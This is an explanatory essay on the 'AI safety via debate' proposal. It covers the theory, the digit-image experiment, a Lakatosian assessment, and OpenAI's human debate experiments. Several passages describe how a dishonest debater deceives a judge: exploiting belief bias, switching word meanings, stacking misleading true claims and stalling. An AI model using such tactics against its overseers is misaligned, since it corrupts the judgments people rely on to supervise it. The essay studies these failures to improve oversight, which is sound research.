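# AI safety via debate: its theoretical promises and its experimental record

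## The debate game and how a research programme is judged

AI safety via debate is a method for training and supervising AI systems on questions whose answers human supervisors cannot find or check without help. Two AI systems argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, and training rewards the system the judge declares the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI, hoping that telling the truth would be the best way to win. Since then, theorists have revised its mathematics, and experimenters have staged debates between people and between language models, some of which were trained to debate.

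### The problem of supervising a stronger system

Training an AI system to do what people want usually requires people to supply the training signal, and how they can supply it depends on the task. A person can show a robot how to pick up a block, and the robot can learn by imitation. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip for an oddly jointed robot, but anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one, which training can then reward.

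Both approaches fail when the flaw in an answer is too subtle for a person to notice, even after reading the explanation. A second AI system could point the flaw out, but the person may not be able to tell whether the alleged flaw is real, so the criticism needs to be criticised in turn, and so on. Irving and colleagues arrived at debate by following this regress to its end. In debate, two systems criticise each other until the remaining dispute is simple enough for a person to settle. Debate belongs to a wider family of methods that researchers call scalable oversight.

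The 2018 paper compares these levels of difficulty with classes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. NP contains the problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. The usual example is a large sudoku, which is slow to fill in but quick to check. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on turns.

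If the judge is a polynomial-time program *H* that returns yes or no, judging a question *q* directly, as *H*(*q*), can answer only questions in P. If one system supplies evidence *x*, the judge can answer any question in NP, which has the form "there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) is yes". Adding an opponent changes the form to "there is an *x* such that, for every reply *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) is yes". Each further move adds another "there is" or "for every". *AI safety via debate* proves that when the number of moves may grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play can answer any question in PSPACE. It calls these arguments "analogies only", since a human judge is not a polynomial-time program and tractable training is not expected to reach all of PSPACE.

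### The rules

The simplest version of the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads everything and picks the winner, under an instruction such as "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing".
5. One debater wins exactly what the other loses, which makes the game zero-sum.

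Irving and colleagues illustrated the debate game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would choose Bob. Alice then objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the judge switches to Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. Feeling certain is not a good reason for the judge to stop earlier, because a judge could have felt certain of Bali after the opening answers and of Alaska after the passport objection, and at least one of those judgments would have been wrong.

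This exchange leaves out many considerations, such as the beaches and the weather in Alaska in February. A full case for either destination would be a tree of points, counterpoints and further replies, far too big to read, and the debate follows only one branch. The idea is that each debater steers towards the opponent's weakest point, so a claim that survives on that branch would probably have survived on the others. Similarly, the best opening move in Go depends on every possible continuation, yet one game between two strong players is decent evidence about which move is best. The rules are also stricter than in ordinary conversation because the debate follows a single branch. If Alice answers the Bali proposal with "wait, no, Hawaii", she loses, because she has conceded that Alaska was not the best answer.

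All of this depends on strong opponents. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, said in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan that a transcript in which one side seems to win is evidence for that side's answer only if the other side raised the objections worth raising. Debate is therefore mainly a source of training signal. The two debaters would normally be copies of one model, trained by competing against each other. This method, called self-play, had already produced superhuman Go programs. As the model gets better at finding flaws in arguments, so does its opponent. The hoped-for result is an equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone, in which both tell the truth because every lie loses. People need not judge every round, since a second model can learn to predict their verdicts. After training, the user can take the answer from step two and skip the argument.

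### What the experiments compare

The rules let debaters choose what to defend, but in experiments the researcher usually assigns one of them the correct answer and the other an incorrect one. Irving and colleagues recommended this, particularly for human debaters, who may be honest out of habit. They reasoned that if the honest debater beats every liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to play well would find it.

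The most basic comparison is with an unaided judge, who answers the question alone. Beating that baseline shows less than one might think, because a judge who hears a debate also picks up facts along the way. Researchers therefore use a second comparison, consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, with no opponent. A consultant supplies facts and persuasion too. What consultancy lacks is somebody with a reason to expose a false claim, so the difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy is a better measure of what the opponent contributes. (It may flatter debate somewhat, since the assignment obliges the consultant to defend wrong answers that a freely choosing adviser might have avoided.)

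Debate experiments also need debaters who are better than the judge, and these are hard to find. In 2018 AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks worth arguing about, so Irving and colleagues suggested showing the debaters an image or a text, hiding it from the judge, and limiting how much of it the debaters can reveal. This design, called information asymmetry, replaces "thinks better" with "knows more", in the paper's words. It is an imperfect substitute because a gap in information is easier to close than a gap in reasoning ability. A debater can supply missing information by quoting the decisive sentence, but a judge who cannot follow a chain of reasoning gains little from seeing one more line of it.

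### Lakatos on stubbornness and progress

When a proposal has failed and been repaired several times, it can be hard to tell whether its supporters are being patient or merely stubborn. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics, developed a standard for judging such cases. He stated it at length in his essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970).

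Lakatos rejected the simple view that a failed prediction refutes a theory and that honest scientists then drop it. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's mechanics, and Lakatos thought they were right to keep the theory anyway. Newton's laws yield no predictions about the night sky without assumptions about the masses and positions of the planets and how telescopes work, so a wrong prediction shows only that at least one of the laws or assumptions is false.

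Lakatos therefore judged series of theories, which he called research programmes. Each has a hard core of claims that its supporters have decided not to give up, surrounded by a protective belt of further assumptions that they adjust when a test goes badly. Lakatos accepted such adjustments, but he called a programme progressive only if the adjusted theory predicts something new and at least some of the new predictions come true. A programme that only explains facts already known is degenerating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives one of his favourite examples of each. Halley used Newton's mechanics to predict when and where a comet would return, and it did. Marxists expected the first socialist revolution in the most industrialised society, and after it happened in Russia they produced a theory to explain why.

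The standard gives a programme time to develop. Newton began with a single pointlike planet circling a fixed pointlike sun, which contradicts his own third law, and moved on to better models in an order he could largely foresee. Lakatos considered it "dangerous methodological cruelty" to hold such early versions to strict tests, and he asked only that novel predictions be confirmed every now and then. He also argued that a programme is defeated only by a rival that explains its successes and predicts more, not by an experiment alone. A debate experiment with no comparison condition is therefore a poor test by this standard, because it leaves out the rival.

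### When a result counts as predicted

This standard depends on what "new" means. In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed to count a fact as novel if it was not part of the problem that the theory was built to solve. Carrier's *On Novel Facts* (1988) quotes John Worrall's blunter version of the rule, that one may not use the same fact twice, first to construct a theory and then to support it. Philosophers call this use-novelty. Mercury's orbit is novel in this sense for general relativity because Einstein did not use it to construct the theory, although it was already known. The more obvious definition is temporal and counts a fact as novel only if nobody knew it when the theory was built. That definition would deny Einstein credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, which most physicists and philosophers want to give him.

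Alan Musgrave objected that use-novelty makes evidence depend on a scientist's biography. Two scientists could reach the same theory by different routes, and the same fact would then support one scientist's theory and not the other's. Carrier adds that the biography often cannot be recovered. Historians still disagree about which puzzle led Lavoisier to study combustion, and his oxygen theory would have a different list of supporting facts under each account.

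In his mature account, Worrall asks whether the fact was *needed* to build the theory, whatever its author had in mind. He describes this account in *Theory-Confirmation and History* (2006) as logical, despite its historical look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) reports his example. The wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of sodium light. A physicist can work it out from the fringes in a two-slit experiment, but those fringes then give no independent support to the claim that light is a wave, because they were used to set a value that the theory does not specify. If the same wavelength correctly predicts the result of another experiment, that result does support the claim.

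This version applies quite directly to debate. A research team has to choose the length of the debate, the judge's instructions and the rules on quotation. If the team tries several settings and reports the one in which honest debaters won, it has chosen the settings to fit the result. A win on fresh questions with the settings unchanged would be much stronger evidence.

Philosophers disagree about whether it matters that a theory predicted its evidence in advance. John Stuart Mill thought successful prediction impressed only the ignorant, and John Maynard Keynes called its special virtue "altogether imaginary". On their view, only the fit between theory and evidence matters, whichever came first. They have a point that the order alone makes no difference. The best reply in the encyclopedia entry comes from Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober, who observe that someone who has all the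 data can fit a theory to its random errors, which is impossible for someone who hasn't seen the data. This risk is greatest when effects are small and the experimenter has many choices to make, as is often the case in experiments on debate.

### Repairing a theorem

Part of the debate literature consists of proofs, and Lakatos gave a separate account of proofs in his earlier work on mathematics, *Proofs and Refutations*. *Proofs and Refutations* is a classroom dialogue about Euler's conjecture that in any polyhedron the number of vertices, minus edges, plus faces, equals two. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a student then presents a cube with a cubical hole sealed inside it, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

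One response, which Lakatos called monster-barring, is to declare that the hollow cube was never a polyhedron. This saves the conjecture but teaches nothing. A better response is to return to Cauchy's proof, which begins by removing one face and stretching the remaining surface flat. The hollow cube can't be flattened this way, so the class restricts the theorem to polyhedra that can. This is called lemma incorporation, because the step that the counterexample violated becomes part of the theorem. Another counterexample, a cube with a smaller cube sitting on one face, forces a second condition.

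Adding a condition to a theorem can advance knowledge, even though the theorem then covers fewer cases and so looks like a retreat by the 1970 criterion. Mathematicians now know what the proof depended on and can ask which objects have that property. The value of the repair depends on whether anyone can check the condition and on how many interesting cases satisfy it.

### A hard core for debate

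Debate does not fit Lakatos's framework neatly. Experiments cannot refute its theorems, but they can test whether real judges and trained models are enough like the ones in the theorems. Debate is also engineering, so a researcher who finds liars winning can change the rules and run the game again, unlike an astronomer who finds a planet off course. Such a redesign is legitimate, though it can be hard to tell from an excuse until the next test. Irving and colleagues also opened their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", to testing by calling its truth in any particular setting an empirical matter. Lakatos would have expected a programme's founders to shield that claim.

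They did not describe debate in Lakatos's terms, so the following division is a reconstruction. The hard core consists of two claims. The first is that some set of rules for a zero-sum debate lets an honest debater beat an equally capable dishonest one on a usefully wide range of questions. Without this, training would not favour honesty. The second is that a judge much weaker than the debaters can apply those rules correctly, because the judge only has to follow one contested line of argument. Without this, the method would not help with systems stronger than their supervisors.

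The protective belt holds the assumptions that researchers can swap while keeping the core:

- the particular rules, such as turn order, length and what a debater must commit to in advance;
- the judge's freedom from bias, and willingness to let one exposed falsehood sink a persuasive case;
- the debaters' computing power, which the 2018 theorem leaves unlimited and which obfuscated arguments, long false arguments whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate, would later call into question;
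- the success of self-play in getting near an equilibrium;
- the use of hidden texts to stand in for superior reasoning.

Self-play seems to belong in the belt, because the 2018 paper presents it as a further hope, conditional on the central claim. One could argue for putting it in the core, since the proposal was for a training method. With self-play in the belt, a failed training run would count first against the algorithm used, and only then against debate.

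The paper also has something like what Lakatos called a positive heuristic, a plan made in advance for dealing with problems. If human judges prove too biased, it suggests taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, changing the instructions, confining debate to questions that people judge well, or training the judges. A later study that adopts one of these changes is following the plan, which counts in the programme's favour, although suggesting a change is much weaker than predicting that it will work.

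The core is hard to refute because it asserts that suitable rules exist, and however many sets of rules fail, another might still work. Evidence against it would have to be a long run of protocols that each explained the last failure but predicted no success of their own, especially if a rival method of oversight was doing better in the meantime.

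## What the 2018 paper proved, measured and promised

Irving and colleagues supported their case for debate with a theorem about idealised players and a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. They hoped the method would achieve much more than either result showed, and they spent much of the paper explaining how it might fail.

### The theorem

Chess puzzles show why optimal debate before a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, because the judge's reach grows with each move. Suppose Alice claims that White can force a certain result, Bob denies it, and the judge knows the rules but has no skill. With no moves, the judge can only look at the board and see whether Black is already in checkmate. If Alice may make one move, the judge can settle "mate in one" puzzles, because Alice wins exactly when there is a move that gives checkmate. Bob's reply adds a "for every",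 so two moves can settle whether White has a move after which no reply saves Black's queen. A third move brings "mate in two" within reach: there is a white move *x* such that, for every black reply *y*, there is a white move *z* that gives checkmate. In symbols, where *H* is the judge's check of the moves and the final position:

∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*, *z*)

If both debaters play optimally, the one who is right always wins. If the formula is true, Alice has a first move that leaves her with a winning answer to anything Bob does. If it is false, Bob has a reply to every first move that leaves Alice without a winning answer, and he will find it. The same reasoning works for any number of moves, because negating a statement swaps "there is" and "for every" throughout, which gives the winning strategy to the other player.

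Games of this kind can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. A program can work out the winner by trying every line of play in turn, which takes a very long time but little memory, since the program can discard each line before starting the next. Irving and colleagues cited a textbook result for the converse, that every problem in PSPACE can be expressed as such a game. They also illustrated the main idea with a debate about a long simulation. Suppose Alice claims to know the final state of a program that runs for a trillion steps. She must also state where the program stood halfway. If her final state is wrong, at least one half of her account contains an error, and Bob picks that half. Alice then has to state the midpoint of that half, and the process repeats. About 40 halvings reduce a trillion steps to a single one, which the judge can run.

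Complexity theorists had known for 25 years that debates have this power. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistic Debate Systems*, a journal version of results from 1993, described a voter who catches only a few bits of a debate between two candidates, and showed that the right format still lets the voter judge it. Their result is stronger in one respect than the 2018 theorem. As Drucker summarises it in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, every problem in PSPACE has a debate of polynomial length in which the judge inspects only a constant number of bits. The 2018 paper added the proposal to train AI systems on such a game.

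### Seven primes up to 16

Irving and colleagues used counting prime numbers as an example, and a small case shows how the judge catches a lie. Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The rules require her to split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob then chooses the half he disputes.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count |
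|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not |

Bob disputes Alice's claim that 15 is prime, the judge notices that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but she couldn't leave it out, because the judge would have noticed that two halves didn't add up to their total. If she had said six and split the count truthfully, Bob would have had no false claim to dispute. The judge only has to add pairs of numbers and test one number at the end, not count the primes.

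The debaters have a much harder job. A debate about how many numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits are prime needs only about 1,000 halvings, but Bob must know at each one which of Alice's subtotals is false. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cited would need roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ steps to count those primes, more than any computer could carry out. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, later relaxed that assumption.

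The theorem also assumes a judge who never makes a mistake. A person who misjudges one final step in a thousand would be fairly reliable if those steps came up at random, but a liar who knows the judge's weak spots will steer the debate towards them. The theorem further assumes that both players play perfectly, which no trained system does. As an analogy, the theorem still gives a reason to think that a judge's limited ability need not cap what debate can achieve.

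### The experiment with digits

The 2018 experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Irving and colleagues trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognise digits from a few pixels chosen at random from the pen strokes. It identified 59.4% of digits from six pixels, and a second version identified 48.2% from four. The researchers then stopped training the judge. Training it alongside the debaters would have required the correct answers during the games, and a supervisor of a stronger system lacks those answers.

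Both debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong digit that it had to name at the start. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, and the debater whose digit then scored higher with the judge won. A search program, rather than a trained model, chose each debater's moves by trying out 10,000 continuations of the game per move, with full access to the judge. For every image, the liar could try all nine wrong digits and won if any of them succeeded. The researchers averaged three runs of each lie, because a liar who gets nine attempts at a noisy game will sometimes win by luck.

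"AI safety via debate" also reports a version in which the liar did not have to name a digit. The judge picked the most likely of all ten digits, and the liar won if the pick was wrong.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, no named lie | Debate, lie named in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The headline result is the rise from 59.4% to 88.9%, but the middle column is the closest comparison with random pixels because the judge chooses among ten digits in both. In that column, debate adds 15 percentage points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. Making the liar name its false digit in advance, which also means the judge compares only two digits, adds another 14.5 points with six pixels and 25.5 with four. With four pixels, then, most of the improvement depended on a rule that stopped the liar from changing its answer. Without that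 rule, a liar can start by suggesting an 8 and switch to a 9 when the honest debater's pixels rule out the 8.

The lies that still worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The judge was especially easy to convince that a 5 was an 8. The best way to refute that claim would be to show a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest debater could not do this. Irving and colleagues thought this restriction probably caused the pattern.

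In OpenAI's announcement of the paper, Irving and colleagues explained the result by saying that an image probably contains more pixels that convincingly support the truth than a lie. That is plausible for digits, but it gives little reason to expect the same of language. A revealed pixel is always genuine, whereas a sentence can be false, vague, or true but misleading. The judge also saw only six pixels, with no chain of reasoning it could fail to follow. Because the judge was a small neural network, the experiment gives no information about human prejudice or inattention. It did not test self-play either, because the debaters searched instead of learning. It also had no consultancy condition to measure what the opponent contributed.

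The 2018 paper tested natural-language debate between people only in informal games. Two people looked at a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a third, who could not see it, had to decide which animal it showed. The debaters could say anything, but each could reveal one pixel, which was guaranteed to be accurate. In the paper's example, Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, answers that it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and Bob has to invent another explanation. One pixel is enough because Bob can win immediately by revealing it if Alice misstates its colour, so if he doesn't reveal it, he concedes that she is telling the truth.

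Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game. In their announcement, they added that they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar. This is weak evidence, because the players were colleagues who reported no counts, and a photograph of a cat is an unusually good source of small, checkable facts.

### Four promises

Irving and colleagues made the four promises in May 2018. The first is the method's central claim, and they hoped for the other three if the first is true.

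1. Lying is harder than refuting a lie.
2. In every equilibrium, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.
3. Self-play or a similar method can get close to such an equilibrium, and training stays stable once it is there.
4. At equilibrium, the debaters are about as capable as AI systems trained without any safety measures.

The fourth promise matters because developers are less likely to adopt a method that weakens their systems. Irving and colleagues gave some reasons for optimism. Many training methods already need a second network that nobody uses afterwards, so an opponent need not add an unusual burden to training. They also argued that looking for objections to one's own answer is a good way to think. But they accepted that arguing well might take more capacity than knowing the answer, and they noted in the announcement that debate uses more computation than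 training a system to answer directly.

"AI safety via debate" also suggests that debaters could learn to admit ignorance. If a question is too hard to settle in the time available, one debater, Alice, can say so, and her opponent, Bob, must then show that it can be settled. The judge should reward Alice only if she successfully defends this claim, since otherwise "I don't know" would win every debate. Users would notice if debaters always pleaded ignorance, but they might not notice a confident answer to a question that was too hard to settle.

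### The warnings that came with them

The most serious warnings concern the judge. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, which psychologists call belief bias. If Alice opens with a popular falsehood, Bob's rebuttal may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Irving and colleagues took the theorem to imply that once judges pass some threshold of ability, only the debaters' ability limits the method in practice, but they did not know whether people are above that threshold.

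Irving and colleagues imagined a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and Bob defends the lemma. Eventually they reach one small inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". The judge may be able to see that the conclusion follows from the premises without knowing what the words mean, much as anyone can see that if all blorks are green and this is a blork, it is green. Alice can't switch to another line, because she has already committed to where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues expected this account to make readers uneasy, and they asked whether a debater could slip in a step that only looked logical.

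Some questions also depend on many weak pieces of evidence rather than one decisive point. One debater can summarise the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the pieces combine by something as simple as addition, but Irving and colleagues were not sure that it works when the evidence combines in more complex ways.

In a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving described an informal debate about quantum computing in which he argued for the correct answer. The judge misunderstood how he had framed the question and nobody noticed, so his case seemed harder to make than it was. He concluded that debaters may need to hear from the judge during the debate, although the same information could help a liar exploit the judge's biases. He also worried that the method could be circular.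 If judging turns out to require human-level ability, developers would have to build a trustworthy automated judge before training the debaters, and building one is the problem debate was supposed to solve.

A second group of warnings concerns unevenly matched debaters. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies that he cannot refute. Self-play deals with this by using one model for both sides, but equal ability doesn't help when one side has a harder task. Irving gave the Future of Life Institute the example of a debate about whether black swans exist, in a world that contains exactly one. The honest debater has to find that swan to refute a liar who simply says there are none.

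Irving and colleagues proposed giving each debater access to the other's activations, the internal numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its output. They expected this to make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". But the central claim requires Bob to convince the judge that Alice is lying, and he may know that she is without being able to show it. By 2019 Irving hoped that interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's internal numbers represent, would let Bob point to the evidence inside Alice's network, since otherwise nobody can check an accusation about her motives.

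Training could fail even if the rules are sound. Irving and colleagues described a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, lose the skill of exposing lies because they no longer meet any, and then cannot respond when one of them starts lying again. Training each debater against older versions of its opponent might prevent this. They had no theory of why self-play should settle near an equilibrium, and only hoped that debaters near one would behave almost as well as debaters at one. A game that rewards only winning may also encourage a losing debater to gamble on a misleading argument.

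"AI safety via debate" suggested short statements as protection against a system that can talk a judge into doing something harmful. It argued that a single short sentence is unlikely to be enough to manipulate the judge, and that if the manipulation takes several, the opponent has time to expose it. This works only if the opponent recognises the attempt early and the judge is still willing to listen.

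The last main warning is that the halving method fails on some questions. If each step of a simulation involves chance, as in a weather forecast, Alice can choose the random events so that each step looks plausible but the final result is wildly improbable. Bob then has no false step to point to. Fixing the random numbers in advance restores the theorem, but Irving and colleagues doubted that any practical system could learn to play the resulting game. Even simple statistics are awkward. To settle the average height of the world's population, debaters would have to keep halving the population until they reached one person. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that it would be "super embarrassing" if a safety method could not answer such questions quickly. For averages, he proposed picking one person at random and penalising the debater by the square of the error, which makes stating the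 true average the best strategy. He had no settled answer for hunches based on long experience, such as a feeling that it will rain tomorrow.

### An early theoretical test

Eighteen months after the proposal, Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a version of debate simple enough to solve exactly. In their model, the world is a long list of facts called features, and the answer to a question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Each debater states an answer and then reveals one feature per round. Lying about a feature is pointless because the judge can check it. The judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly on each revealed feature, but ignores the fact that the debaters chose what to reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate does better.

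If the answer depends on no more features than there are rounds, the debate gives the correct answer, because either debater could reveal everything relevant alone. Kovařík and Carey showed that with even one more feature than rounds, the error can be as large as the scale allows. Suppose a debate has ten rounds, and the answer is 1 only if eleven features all have some very unlikely value, which they do. The honest debater reveals ten of them, the dishonest debater spends ten turns on irrelevant facts, and the judge remains almost certain that the eleventh feature does not have the required value.

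Other questions keep the judge undecided or changing sides. If the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of features are "on", a judge who has seen all but one may still consider both answers equally likely. If the judge expects most features to be "off", each new "on" reverses a confident opinion. Irving and colleagues had said that debate is failing if each statement still changes the judge's mind at the end, and this happens in the model. Kovařík and Carey also constructed questions that reward stalling, where the liar reveals an unlikely problem and the honest debater needs one or more turns to reveal an equally unlikely fact that solves it.

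"AI safety via debate" derives a simple check from the model: run the debate again with the speaking order reversed. If the result changes a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. The MNIST figures fit this reasonably well, although they measure wins, not estimates. In games with four pixels where the liar did not have to name a digit, the honest debater won 68.4% when moving second and only 51.0% when moving first. When the liar had to name its digit, the gap shrank to about three points.

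Debate does better in the model when the pieces of evidence are independent. Independent evidence adds up on a log-odds scale, and each debater's best strategy is to reveal the strongest facts on their own side. But a debate that stops early can still favour a side with a few strong points over one with many modest ones. For example, suppose a judge starts undecided, and there are three facts favouring "yes", with strengths 3, 2 and 1, and four favouring "no", each with strength 2. The full evidence comes to 6 − 8 = −2, or about a 12% chance of "yes". After two rounds the judge has heard the best two facts from each side, which come to 5 − 4 = +1, and considers "yes" 73% likely. Four rounds are enough to correct this, fewer than the seven that the general guarantee would require for seven facts.

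Kovařík and Carey also proved a limit on the error when each argument reveals only part of a feature and later features matter less and less. The error then shrinks quickly with more rounds, and after sixteen it is at most a sixteenth of the range of possible answers.

These results do not contradict the 2018 theorem, because the debaters in this model can only reveal individual facts. They cannot make a broad claim and then defend its parts, an ability that Kovařík and Carey considered critical to debate's success. In the prime-counting game, if each feature recorded whether one number is prime, the debaters would need sixteen rounds to guarantee the right count of primes up to 16. When Alice gives subtotals instead, she commits to an answer for every range, and Bob can expose a false one in four rounds.

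## Debates between people at OpenAI and the obfuscated-argument problem

Language models in 2019 could not hold a debate worth judging. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, published that year, Irving and his OpenAI colleague Amanda Askell therefore proposed experiments in which two people argue and a third decides who is right. These experiments need no machine learning, and they isolate the question of whether people are good enough judges. When they announced the paper on OpenAI's website, Irving and Askell wrote that the company was starting this research and hiring for it.

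The OpenAI researchers wanted to know whether the *winning* strategy is honest, which is harder to establish than whether honest people usually win. Debaters picked at random may just be bad at lying, and a practised liar might later beat everyone. Experts have the same weakness, since few of them have ever had to build a consistent false story. The cat-and-dog game from 2018 had this problem too. A judge could ask both players to name as many details of the photograph as possible in 15 seconds, and the honest player would win because people are slow at inventing details, though an AI system might not be.

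Irving and Askell preferred debates between experts before a lay judge, on questions with an agreed answer. They had tried a few on theoretical computer science, including one on whether P is probably equal to BPP, a class whose programs may also use random numbers and make occasional errors. Even the layperson who sat through that whole debate misunderstood the question and chose the liar. In the next debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout.

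### Physics for lay judges

A team at OpenAI took up the work in the second half of 2019. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how the design changed. At first the debaters alternated free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read the transcripts. The team planned to compare judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and their accuracy after reading a single explanation of either the correct or an incorrect answer. The single-explanation setup is close to what researchers now call consultancy.

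The team dropped both comparisons. The online workers rushed, and the results were still unreliable when the team switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate. Measuring a small advantage precisely seemed of little use while the rules had obvious flaws. The new target was for judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. This was a sensible way to develop rules quickly, but it meant the team did not measure what the opponent contributed.

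The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight of water. The team wanted problems that the debaters understood well and that attentive judges often got wrong. They rejected a question about slinkies because, although videos showed what the slinky does, no debater could explain why, and the team did not expect debate to work when a debater's only reason was "I have seen it happen".

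### Repairing the rules

The team repeatedly ran debates, described what went wrong and changed the rules. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) lists the problems and the fixes.

The first problem was evasion. When the honest debater asked whether the water level would still be the same if the ice varied in density, the dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question to gain control of the conversation. The judge could not keep track of which objections the debaters had answered. The team therefore divided the debate into rounds. In each round, both debaters write at the same time, supporting their position with two to four claims in no more than 250 characters, and then object to parts of each other's case. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. The next round is only about one challenged objection, and whoever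 wins the last round wins the debate.

A dishonest debater can still mislead the judge with claims that are all true but together suggest a false answer, because the honest debater then has no false claim to pursue. Barnes and Christiano addressed this with a method they called meta-debate, in which every round also includes the question of which answer is better, given everything both sides have just said. The honest debater can continue the debate on that question and explain why the true claims do not support the conclusion. Asking which answer is *better* also means the judge does not have to decide whether a sentence like "the King of France is bald" is false or merely odd.

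Ambiguity was harder to fix. In a debate about an iceberg containing an air bubble, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice together with its bubble, whose total displacement does not change, or the ice alone, which does displace more than before. The dishonest debater claimed the first meaning when the honest debater disputed that the water would spill, and the second when the honest debater disputed that displacement increased. The honest debater could not reliably explain this switch in 250 characters to a judge who had just learned what displacement was.

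The researchers' fix was cross-examination. The rules save a copy of each debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so it cannot tailor its answer to later arguments. If it consistently answers "the ice alone", the honest debater attacks the step from there to spilling water. If it consistently includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If its answers vary, the honest debater asks several times and shows the judge the contradiction. Barnes told Filan that she had first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, which was hopeless because there were too many. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, came up with the idea of questioning a copy.

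Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team used a substitute in which the players went back to a statement and replayed the debate from there if an answer about it surprised the opponent. This depends on good faith, because a losing liar could force repeated restarts. Barnes and colleagues also sketched a version with teams of two, which they had not tested. The questioned debater's teammate, who has seen only the earlier part of the debate, answers the same question. If the challenger's teammate can tell the two answers apart, the challenger's team wins the debate. One reader pointed out that a blind guess would succeed half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of winning should issue a challenge, even a baseless one.

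Cross-examination has another problem when the debaters are AI systems. A dishonest debater must be unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own earlier copies, even though all of them are copies of the same model. The team compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two pairs of identical players, where partners have no secret way to coordinate but lose unless they choose the same move. They suspected that such a game has no equilibrium. If so, the 2018 hope that both debaters are honest in every equilibrium would be of little use for debates with cross-examination.

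The next rule change concerned who chooses the subject of each round. A judge would have to guess, since a layperson cannot tell which of two physicists has made the mistake. If the rules pick one of the debaters at random, a liar can return to the same question whenever its turn comes, and the debate never reaches anything simple enough to judge. Barnes and Christiano therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score for the right to choose. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can do this several times, because exposing the mistake will earn the points back. A liar facing an honest argument keeps losing points without finding a mistake. If neither debater will give up points, the debate ends.

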